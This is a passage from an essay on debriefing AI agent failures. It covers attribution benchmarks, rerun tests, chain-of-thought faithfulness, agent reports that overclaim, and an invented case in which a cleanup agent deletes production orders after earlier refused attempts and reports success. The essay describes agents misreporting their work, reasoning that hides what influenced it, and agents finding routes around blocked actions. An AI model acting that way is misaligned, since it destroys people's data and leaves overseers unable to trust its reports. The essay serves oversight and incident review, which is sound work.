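| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

The long-run percentages all correspond to a set of 28 runs, so the best and worst of the recent models are only four runs apart. Naming the right agent was easier, and scores ranged from 57% to 82%. A specialised method, *FALAT* (2026), reached 46% and 29% on the same benchmark with older models, no better than asking a newer model directly.

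In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They collected 148 transcripts containing 841 errors and asked models to find each error and give its type. In one transcript, an agent meant to print the first 20 entries of a folder but printed the first 20 characters, one per line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%, but that result is from May 2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

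Other researchers classify failures instead of locating them. The MAST taxonomy lists 14 types, drawn from 150 runs. Such a list gives reviewers a shared vocabulary but can't establish causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that one MAST type, failure to verify work, also appears often in successful runs.

Their own example comes from a set of simulated attacks on agents. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a service's response, but about 85% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

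### Why the right step is hard to name

Some of the models' errors may be errors in the answer key. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 Who&When cases and found the official answer uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the official answer in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked 289 runs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thought it fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that the models' low scores are largely due to the benchmarks. That seems too generous to the models, because GPT-5 still missed nearly half of the cases with a clear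 answer.

The first visible error may also not be the decisive one. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, they mark the checker's step as decisive, because the run was recoverable until then. The step that matters can also come before the most obvious one. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where the agent decided on it.

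Which step counts as decisive in the deletion of Grigorev's database depends on the definition. The destroy command deleted the data, and the agent had made that command dangerous by replacing the state file. By Chen and colleagues' rule, the decisive step was probably Grigorev's approval, since he could still have refused. A benchmark has to choose one of these steps, but a debrief can consider all three, and a fix at any of them could have saved the data.

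Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by customer-service agents and found only 66 (11%) in which an action had made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Such runs are usually labeled at the point where the agent gave up, near the end. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right in 67% to 96% of cases across the benchmarks they examined. On failures whose decisive step a rerun could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance.

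Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by inserting a known error into a successful run. *Who&When Pro* used this method to produce 12,326 failures. But inserted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that a simple word-counting program, reading each step in isolation, identified 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the systems. General-purpose models scored 56% to 59% on one of these systems, while models trained on its labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. A team that buys an AI tool for diagnosing failures should therefore test it on some of its own old incidents.

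Reviewers also need to see what each agent read, not just what it wrote. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the transcripts, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 17%.

### Testing a cause by rerunning

Someone who reads a transcript can propose a cause, but has to rerun the task to test it. The replay procedure from *ReplayRCA* does this by changing a single step, and it includes an important control. It also reruns the agent's original action from the same point, like a placebo in a drug trial, and subtracts its success rate:

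effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action as a placebo, the run succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a reviewer could have attributed those successes to a useless change.

In one of the benchmark's cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an email that lacked required information. Seven of the 13 models tested chose to replace the email, and each of their replacements worked in all five reruns, compared with one of five for the original. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of the reruns with its change succeeded, while three of five did with the original refund. A manager reading these two diagnoses might easily have found them equally convincing.

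The best model's changes raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points over 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, so a team that uses an AI analyst should ask it more than once.

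Five reruns with a change and five without are enough to detect only a large effect. If the change makes no difference and four of the ten reruns succeed, at least three of those successes will be in the group with the change about 26% of the time. If six succeed, a five-to-one split in favor of the change will occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

A successful rerun shows that a change can prevent the failure, but the failure may have other causes. Ma and colleagues tested proposed causes by editing an agent's plan or instructions and rerunning the task, and found that several different changes could repair the same run. Their edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on their two main sets of tasks. The reruns supported or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed causes and left the rest undecided.

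The restored copy also has to behave like the original system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies lacked the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed program in place of a model. A team should still rerun the task unchanged and compare the rerun with the original before testing a change.

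If an agent's mistake also changed the system, a valid rerun requires restoring the system as well as correcting what the agent reads. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each bug came with a clean copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. If an engineer removes the old state file from an agent's conversation but leaves it on the disk, a rerun will test a situation that could never have occurred.

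A model that can explain a failure can't necessarily prevent one. *ReplayRCA* tested four models on the same 62 failures under two conditions. In one, the model read the finished run and knew it had failed. In the other, it watched the run unfold and could change one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol's changes raised the success rate by 45 points when it had read the finished run and by 31 points when it watched the run unfold. The other three models showed no significant gap between the conditions. Hindsight bias in people is a reasonable comparison, and a team shouldn't choose an AI supervisor by how well it explains past incidents.

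### Reasoning written before an action

An agent's chain of thought comes before the action and can influence it. If an engineer asks for an explanation afterwards, the model writes one from whatever text it still has, including the engineer's question. If the question is "Why did you ignore the freeze?", the model may give a plausible reason for ignoring it even if the instruction was no longer in its input when it acted.

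Researchers test the chain of thought by asking a question with and without a hint, such as "the answer is C". If the model changes its answer to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model appeared to work through the problem, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and invented an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

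Estimates of how often models admit using a hint vary widely. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with six kinds of hint in which the rate was generally under 20%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight models, all influenced by hints. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining 32% or so, it acknowledged the hint in both. In total, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the answer in about 33%. The two studies used different models and hints, and they may have counted different things as an acknowledgement. The second result is still a strong reason to save the chain of thought, since someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

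A model's written reasoning is probably more trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that support this, and one showing that models can keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others but far from perfect. A long chain of thought about a difficult bug may therefore be more useful to reviewers than a one-line reason for running an ordinary command. Applying this to agents is an inference, because most of the hint experiments used short questions.

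Reviewers can test the causes an agent gives in its chain of thought. Suppose an agent wrote that it deleted some files because a customer had asked for a clean start. Reviewers can remove the customer's message, rerun the task 20 times from that point and see whether the deletions stop. If they continue at the same rate, the message wasn't the main cause.

### What agents' reports leave out

Many supervisors read only the summary an agent writes when it finishes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and recorded which ones they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss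 defects that the researchers had planted.

*AgentSWE* (2026) checked reports by agents that had built or improved other agents. Nine reports made claims that the records didn't support, and all nine said the work was complete. Six of the nine came from building tasks, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success. An agent that reports a problem is therefore probably right, but claims of success need checking. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation to link such claims to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system.

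Omissions are harder to notice than false claims. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 37 coding tasks and prepared thousands of questions about details such as failed attempts, workarounds and remaining risks. Someone with the agent's complete record could answer 92.7% of the questions, compared with 52.0% for someone with only its reports. The reports often mentioned a problem without enough detail to be useful.

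When Xu and colleagues put the questions directly to the agents, they answered 93.6% correctly, so they had the information and had left it out. This is consistent with the warning about explanations given afterwards, because the questions were about what had happened, which the agent could look up in its own record. A supervisor can reasonably ask an agent which tests failed and what it tried next, ideally before the session ends. The agent's account of why it chose a workaround is much less reliable.

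### Written lessons and another attempt

An agent can also review its own work without human help. In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced a method in which an agent attempts a task, receives feedback such as a failed test, and writes a short lesson in ordinary language. The system adds that lesson to the agent's instructions for the next attempt. In a text game about household chores, agents using this method completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, while agents that only retried stopped improving much earlier.

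The comparison with simple retries is essential because an agent can solve more tasks by trying repeatedly, without learning anything. If each attempt independently has a 28% chance of success, the agent will solve about 80% of tasks within five attempts, provided something tells it when to stop.

Reflexion also depended on the quality of its feedback. It raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on one set of programming problems but lowered it from 80% to 77% on another. The agent wrote its own tests for both sets and had no reason to reconsider a solution that passed them. In the second set, about 16% of the solutions that passed were wrong, compared with about 1% in the first.

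Self-review without outside feedback can make a model's answers worse. Jie Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after a second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Developers now train models to check their reasoning as they go, so current models may do much better. But a model that rereads its own answer still has no new evidence about whether the answer is right.

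Models also seem less likely to correct a statement when it appears as their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same wrong claims either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory file. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from another source. People in the symbol game similarly learned more from others' failures than from their own, but wounded self-esteem is unlikely to explain the result in models. An easy precaution is to give the transcript to a fresh session and present it as another agent's work.

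### Memory that carries lessons to new tasks

Reflexion has an agent retry the same task, while newer methods try to improve performance on different tasks. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) has an agent judge whether each run succeeded and draw a few general strategies from it. The agent later retrieves the strategies that seem relevant to a new task. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on a benchmark of web tasks from 40.5% to 48.8%.

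With this method, the agent learns from failures as well as successes. On the benchmark's shopping tasks, including failures raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, a difference of about six tasks. When the researchers added failures to an older memory method, its performance fell slightly. This is weak evidence that a record of failures helps only if the method can turn it into usable advice.

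*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps lessons as separate entries in a growing "playbook" and edits them one at a time, because a model that rewrites its whole memory can lose most of it. In one example, an agent with a memory of 18,282 tokens had a success rate of 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, which was worse than the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

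The playbook improved performance on agent tasks by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the system could often learn from whether its code ran, without seeing the correct answers. Such feedback isn't always available. On a task of labelling items in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the system saw the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't.

An agent that judges its own success may also store lessons from failed runs as if those runs had succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif had a mid-sized open model judge customer-service runs from their transcripts, and it labelled 99% of them failures. Its confidence scores ranked successful and failed runs no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a polite closing message could follow either result. A stronger model might do better, but checking the database would show whether a run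 had succeeded.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a more careful way to choose what to change after failures in which the information the agent needed was missing, degraded, buried or mixed with misleading material. An analysis agent compares failed and successful runs. If the cause remains unclear, it edits the information at one decision point and replays only that decision. The system keeps an explanation only if the evidence separates the failures from the successes. This test would have suited Wu's assistant, which fabricated reports because of old alerts in its chat history.

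### Outside feedback and ground truth

Outside feedback seems to matter more to agents than recordings did to people. The teams in Villado and Arthur's experiment did about as well reviewing from memory as with an objective record. But they had seen the results of their actions, and members could correct each other. An agent reviewing alone has only its transcript, which contains its mistaken assumptions.

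Ground truth in a human debrief mainly establishes what happened. An agent's transcript already does much of that, but the agent usually lacks reliable evidence of whether its result was right, such as a failed test, a database check or a customer's complaint. The doctors in Chicago had both a record of what happened, from the defibrillator, and a standard to judge it against, from the resuscitation guidelines.

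A person can forget bad advice or decide that it doesn't apply, whereas an agent system may insert a bad written lesson into every later run of every copy. But a team can delete the lesson from every copy at once, and can test whether a lesson helps by running the same tasks with and without it.

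## A debriefing procedure for agent failures, with a worked example

A team can debrief an agent failure in eight steps. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole sequence on teams that run agents, so the table gives the support for each step separately. "Judgement" means the step is based on reasoning or common practice rather than experiments.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Contain the failure and save the records | Judgement for containing it; studies of agents for what to save |
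| 2. Choose which events to review | Experiments on people, though few tested this directly |
| 3. Pick the participants and a facilitator | Experiments on people for the facilitator; judgement for the guest list |
| 4. Build a timeline from the transcript and an independent log | Studies of agents |
| 5. Question people without blame | Judgement, backed by surveys of people |
| 6. Rerun the task to test suspected causes | Studies of agents |
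| 7. Choose strong corrective actions and give each an owner | Judgement |
| 8. Check the actions later | Judgement |

The following case is invented. Every night at 8 pm, an agent at a company that sells theatre tickets deletes the test orders that developers created during the day. On 31 October, someone set the test database to shut down at 7 pm to save money. Since then, the agent has usually restarted the database, waited for it and cleared it. On 24 November, it instead found the address of the production database in a shared settings file and deleted 41,382 real customer orders. It had tried the same thing on 5 and 13 November, but the production database rejected both attempts and nobody reviewed them.

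### Containing the failure and saving the records

At 8:31 pm, customer service told the on-call engineer that orders were missing. The engineer disabled the agent's account and paused the other jobs that read the same settings file, since any of them could have found the production address too.

Before restoring the backup, the engineer copied the transcript, the agent's instructions, the settings file, the exact model version and the state of both databases. Restoring first would have overwritten some of this. The copy has to be thorough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a rerun can go differently if the copy lacks even the system's position in a sequence of random numbers.

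The team also has to decide who may turn the agent back on. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) warns that people can treat a repaired service as reason enough to continue, without asking what the failure means for the rest of the work. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to have the power to refuse a restart, and the company to record its reasons whenever it allows one. At the ticket company, the platform lead (the engineer responsible for shared infrastructure) could decide with a colleague who doesn't need the job to run. Test orders can pile up for a week without harm, so the job can stay off until the review is over.

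### Choosing events when there are too many

The deletion obviously needed a full review. The two blocked attempts were easier to miss, because after each refusal the agent started the test database, cleared it and reported "Test data cleared". That was true, so the nightly report looked like any other. Dillon and Tinsley found that even people who know about a near miss tend to count it as a success.

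Singh draws a similar lesson from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People at NASA repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable, and each decision to proceed became a reason to accept the next problem. A team can resist this by writing its rules for reviews before an incident occurs. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and a team should adjust them to its own work.

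| Level | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Harm outside the test systems, or a second blocked attempt on the same live system within 30 days | A one-hour meeting with a facilitator, then reruns |
| Short review | A first blocked attempt on a live system, a run that a supervisor stopped, and a few sampled runs | Three people and three written questions for 15 minutes |
| Automated triage | Everything else, such as refused commands in test systems | Software groups and counts the events, and a person reads the counts each week |

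In the short review, the three people ask what the agent tried to do, what would have happened without the safeguard, and where else the same thing could happen. If the answers are alarming, they can call a full review. The Swiss trial of three-minute debriefs suggests that such brief sessions are worth holding.

Under these rules, the attempt on 5 November would have led to a short review and the one on 13 November to a full review. The full review could have taken place before 18 November, when an engineer, for an unrelated reason, gave the agent's account permission to delete production data.

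Software that sorts these events should group them by the system the agent tried to change, not by the wording of the command. In the invented case, the agent used a different deletion command each time, so a filter that matched text would have recorded two unrelated events instead of a repeat.

The team also samples some runs that nobody flagged, but a simple random sample would rarely include the risky ones. If the company's agents complete 2,000 runs a week and only seven are the nightly clean-up, a random sample of ten runs would include a clean-up run in about one week out of 29. A better method is to list the jobs that can delete data, spend money or contact customers, and pick two successful runs of these at random each week. The team can take two more from the events that automated triage set aside, which also tests whether the triage rules work.

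The reviews take little staff time, about one person's working day each week for 2,000 agent runs. With four blocked attempts and four sampled runs a week, the short reviews take six hours. A full review takes about eight hours of staff time if five engineers and an outside facilitator attend, so one a month adds about two hours a week.

### Picking the participants and a facilitator

Five people attend the review of the deletion, two days after it happened:

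- the on-call engineer
- the developer who wrote the agent's instructions
- the engineer who changed the account's permissions
- the operations worker who scheduled the test database to shut down
- an engineer who runs a similar agent but had no part in this failure

The last person attends partly because people seem to learn more from others' failures than from their own. The manager who sets the other attendees' pay stays away.

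A colleague from another team acts as facilitator. Small trials found little difference between facilitators and written guides, but an outsider is useful here because every participant except the visiting engineer made a decision that contributed to the loss. For short reviews, the team uses the written questions without a facilitator.

### Building the timeline

Before the meeting, the facilitator compares the transcript with the database's own log, which the agent cannot alter. The facilitator also checks that the two systems' clocks agree, because if one is ten minutes slow, a permission change can appear to come after the command it allowed.

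| Time | Agent's transcript | Database and permission logs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Nov, 8:02 pm | Finds the test database off, tries the production address, then starts the test database | One refused deletion in production |
| 13 Nov, 8:03 pm | Does the same with a different command | One refused deletion in production |
| 18 Nov, 11:40 am | No run | An engineer lets the shared account delete production data, so that another job can remove abandoned shopping baskets |
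| 24 Nov, 8:02 pm | Finds the test database off and reads the settings file | Connection to production |
| 24 Nov, 8:04 pm | Deletes all orders and reports "Test data cleared" | 41,382 orders deleted from production |
| 24 Nov, 8:31 pm | No activity | The on-call engineer disables the account |

The team needed the transcript to learn that the agent looked for another address because the test database was off, but without the database log, the final report would have looked plausible. Agents' claims of success are often wrong in experiments, so the team should check the final report.

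The facilitator also reads the transcripts of successful nights. The job ran 25 times from 31 October to 24 November, and on 22 of those nights the agent started the test database and waited. These transcripts give the meeting a standard to compare the failure with, and people seem to find recordings more useful when they have one. They also suggest that the problem starts when the database is off, and that even then the agent goes wrong only about one time in eight.

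The facilitator picks four short excerpts to show: both blocked attempts, the deletion, and one successful night. Everyone can open the full transcript.

### Asking questions without blame

The facilitator opens by saying that the meeting will last an hour, that it won't decide anyone's pay or access, and who will read the notes. The participants then write down what they remember before they see the timeline. They spend the first ten minutes or so agreeing on the order of events, and only then discuss the reasons. The facilitator could ask:

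- To the on-call engineer: "What did the nightly report lead you to believe on 5 November?"
- To the engineer who changed the permissions: "You let the shared account delete production data. That worried me, because the clean-up agent used the same account. What could you see about who was using it?"
- To the operations worker: "How would you have found out that a job needed the test database after 7 pm?"
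- To the visiting engineer, with the transcript cut just before the deletion: "What would you expect the agent to do next?"
- To everyone: "Did anyone notice the refused deletions, and what did they look like at the time?"
- To everyone, near the end: "What advice would you give to the next person who shares an account between two jobs?"

In the invented meeting, the engineer who changed the permissions says that the account page didn't list the jobs using the account. The developer admits seeing the refused deletion on 13 November and assuming that a colleague had mistyped a command. No log contains that assumption, and the developer might not have mentioned it in front of a manager. It shows that the company needs to label each refusal with the name of the job that caused it.

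The evidence for this step comes from surveys, not from experiments on performance, so it rests mostly on judgement.

### Rerunning the failure

After the meeting, the team thinks the failure probably happened because the agent sometimes looks for another database when it finds the test database off. To check, the team builds a copy of the whole system with invented customers, sets the clock to 8 pm, turns the test database off and runs the agent 50 times with nothing else changed. A run counts as a failure if the agent sends a deletion command to the copy of the production database, whether or not the command works. The agent fails in 6 runs, or 12%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%.

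Recreating the conditions matters more than the number of runs. If engineers had tested the agent at noon, with the test database on, it would not have needed to look for another address. They could have seen 50 clean runs without changing anything, and might have concluded that the deletion was a freak event.

Next, the team tries the obvious, easy fix and adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it never to delete production data. Now 2 runs in 50 fail, which is fewer than before, but if the new line made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 27% of the time. Even if the line does help, an agent that fails in 4% of runs would try to delete the company's orders about once a month.

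### Choosing corrective actions

The team compares two proposals.

| | Weak action | Strong action |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Add a warning to the agent's instructions and remind engineers to check shared accounts | Give the clean-up job its own account, which works only on the test database, and remove the production address from the files it can read |
| Owner and date | "The team", as soon as possible | The platform lead, by Friday |
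| Test | None | A colleague tries to delete a production record with the new account, and then the team reruns the agent |
| What it depends on | The agent following the warning and people remembering the reminder | Nobody widening the new account's permissions |

The ranking of actions as strong or weak is untested, but there seems to be little reason to prefer the weak action here, since the strong one takes an afternoon.

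The team adds two smaller changes. The operations worker moves the shutdown from 7 pm to 9 pm, so that the agent normally finds the database on. The developer changes the nightly report to list every refused command and the job that sent it, which should let the team tell the next near miss from an ordinary night.

### Why 50 clean runs are not enough

The team implements the strong action and repeats the test with the test database still off. The agent fails in 0 of 50 runs, so the change very probably helped. If the change had no effect and 6 of the 100 runs were going to fail anyway, all 6 failures would have fallen in the first 50 runs only about 1.3% of the time.

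But a rate well below 12% can still be too high. Suppose the agent now fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

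*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 50 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/50, or about 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). To support a rate below 1%, the team needs about 300 clean runs.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | What that rate would mean for a nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | About 22 failures a year |
| 100 | 3% | About 11 a year |
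| 300 | 1% | About 4 a year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About one every three years |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But even 300 clean runs wouldn't justify giving the agent back its access to production, because losing every order four times a year would ruin the company.

The permission limits the damage a failure can do. An agent that attempts a deletion 22 times a year is a nuisance if its account can't open the production database, but with the old account it would be a disaster. A permission check also returns the same result every time, so the colleague's single attempt with the new account is better evidence about the permission than hundreds of agent runs would be. The agent runs instead test whether the agent will find another way in. Teams need many reruns mainly when they have no such barrier, for example when an agent emails customers and its instructions are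 the only safeguard.

The team should choose the number of runs in advance. If it plans 300 and one fails, the highest plausible failure rate is about 1.6%. To lower that limit to 1%, the team would need about 475 runs in total with no further failures. Discarding the failed run and restarting the count until a clean stretch appears would understate the failure rate.

The rule also applies only to runs like the ones tested. Fifty reruns of one evening show little about an evening when the disk is full or the settings file has changed. Rerunning 30 saved evenings ten times each is more informative than rerunning one evening 300 times.

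### Checking the actions later

A month later, the platform lead confirms that the account still can't open the production database and counts the refused commands. There were none in 30 nights. By the rule of three, the agent could still be issuing such commands on up to 10% of nights, so the reruns remain the better evidence.

The fix is most likely to fail if somebody widens the permissions again, as happened on 18 November. To catch this, an automatic test can use the job's account to try a deletion in a copy of the system every night and alert the platform lead if the deletion succeeds. The team also repeats the 50 reruns whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. The facilitator begins the next full review by asking whether people finished the actions from this one. Armies do the same, although nobody has measured how much it helps.

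### What to ask of the vendor

The ticket company rents its model, so it can't examine the training or look inside the network. It can still complete all eight steps, because none of its corrective actions depends on knowing why the model chose the production address.

The company should still contact the vendor on the first day, before the vendor deletes anything. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI can find the matching logs when a user includes the conversation's ID number when reporting a problem. If the vendor has agreed to store nothing, the company's own transcript may be the only copy.

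The company should ask:

- whether the model or the software around it changed between 31 October and 24 November
- whether other customers have reported similar behaviour
- whether the vendor kept any reasoning text that the customer's transcript lacks
- how long this version of the model will remain available for reruns

The most useful thing the company can send in return is the copied system with its invented customers, along with the result of 6 failures in 50. The copy contains no private data, and the vendor can run it on several versions of the model. The vendor can't diagnose the failure alone either. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may know things the developer doesn't, such as which accounts and permissions they gave the agent.

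Vendors may not answer questions, since developers have little incentive to share their findings with outsiders. This is easier to settle in the contract than after an incident. The contract could require the vendor to preserve records within one working day of a request, announce changes to the model in advance and name someone who will answer technical questions.

### Reports required by law

On the first day, someone outside the debrief should check whether the company must report the incident to an authority, because some reporting deadlines will pass before the review is finished. The table shows how three laws apply to the invented deletion.

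| Law | Who must report | Deadline | The ticket company's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not covered |
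| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Possibly covered if the company falls under EU law, because orders contain names and addresses |

The most relevant law here is EU data protection law, not AI law. It treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach even if nobody stole the data. Restoring the data quickly and completely from backup would reduce the risk to customers, but assessing that risk is a job for a lawyer, not the debrief.

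Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the EU's AI Act as amended in July. Article 73, which requires reports of serious incidents, took effect on 2 August 2026 but applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before those dates. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists such guidance among the Commission's plans for 2026.

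Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so the provider doesn't need to rush the review to meet the deadline. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions as a test before then could break this rule, which is another reason to work on a copy. Most providers will report to national authorities, but a company that built both the model and the system based on it will usually report to the EU's AI Office.

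Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the same Act, and the AI Office has been able to enforce these since August. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January over agents that hacked other organisations. The Act exempts research, and legal experts dispute the suggestion that it covers failures during internal tests. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

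California's 15-day reporting deadline applies to a narrow set of incidents. The law's text, on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) says the term includes a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds deliberate evasion of safeguards. A lost database doesn't qualify, and a state official told a hearing in August that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

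*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses that attack to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The rules are already changing. California's governor ordered new safety plans in September (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and the state announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed laws with their own incident reporting rules (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

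A company that only uses agents can still report critical safety incidents voluntarily. The state portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers.

If a report is necessary, its writer should use the logs and the timeline, and should not attend the debrief. California requires little more than the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, so the writer doesn't need anyone's account of what they were thinking. The two processes can't be completely separate, because if somebody in the debrief reveals that the agent also deleted refund records, the company may have to correct its report. The facilitator should say at the start that facts about who was harmed will be passed on, but explanations of people's decisions will not be volunteered.

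### Why not just fix the agent?

Many engineers would skip most of this procedure. The on-call engineer could have taken five minutes to remove the account's permission to delete production data, and that would have protected the orders better than any debriefing. There is good evidence for this objection. Debriefing experiments measured how well people performed, mostly in simulations, and none showed that debriefings reduce the number of serious incidents at a company.

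The objection is right for most events, so automated triage handles those, and the others usually get a 15-minute debrief. The procedure also puts containment first, so nobody has to wait for a meeting before removing a dangerous permission.

A quick fix after a serious failure depends on the first explanation being complete. At the ticket company, removing the permission would have stopped the other job from deleting abandoned baskets. That job's owner would soon have asked for the permission back, and an engineer who didn't know about the clean-up agent would have had no reason to refuse. The settings file would still have given the production address to every other agent that read it, and the nightly report would still have hidden refused commands. OpenAI's quick repair on 5 July likewise closed one route, and its agents soon found another.

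An engineer alone might eventually have found all of this in the logs. But the logs don't show that the operations worker had no way of knowing about the 8 pm job, or that the developer saw a refusal and took it for a typing error. Learning such things from five people takes an hour in a meeting, and probably longer by messaging each of them.

A team that doubts this can test it with little effort. Before each full review, the engineer who made the quick fix writes down what else needs to change. Afterwards, the team compares that list with the actions it agreed on. If ten reviews in a row add nothing important to the engineer's list, the team should hold fewer of them.
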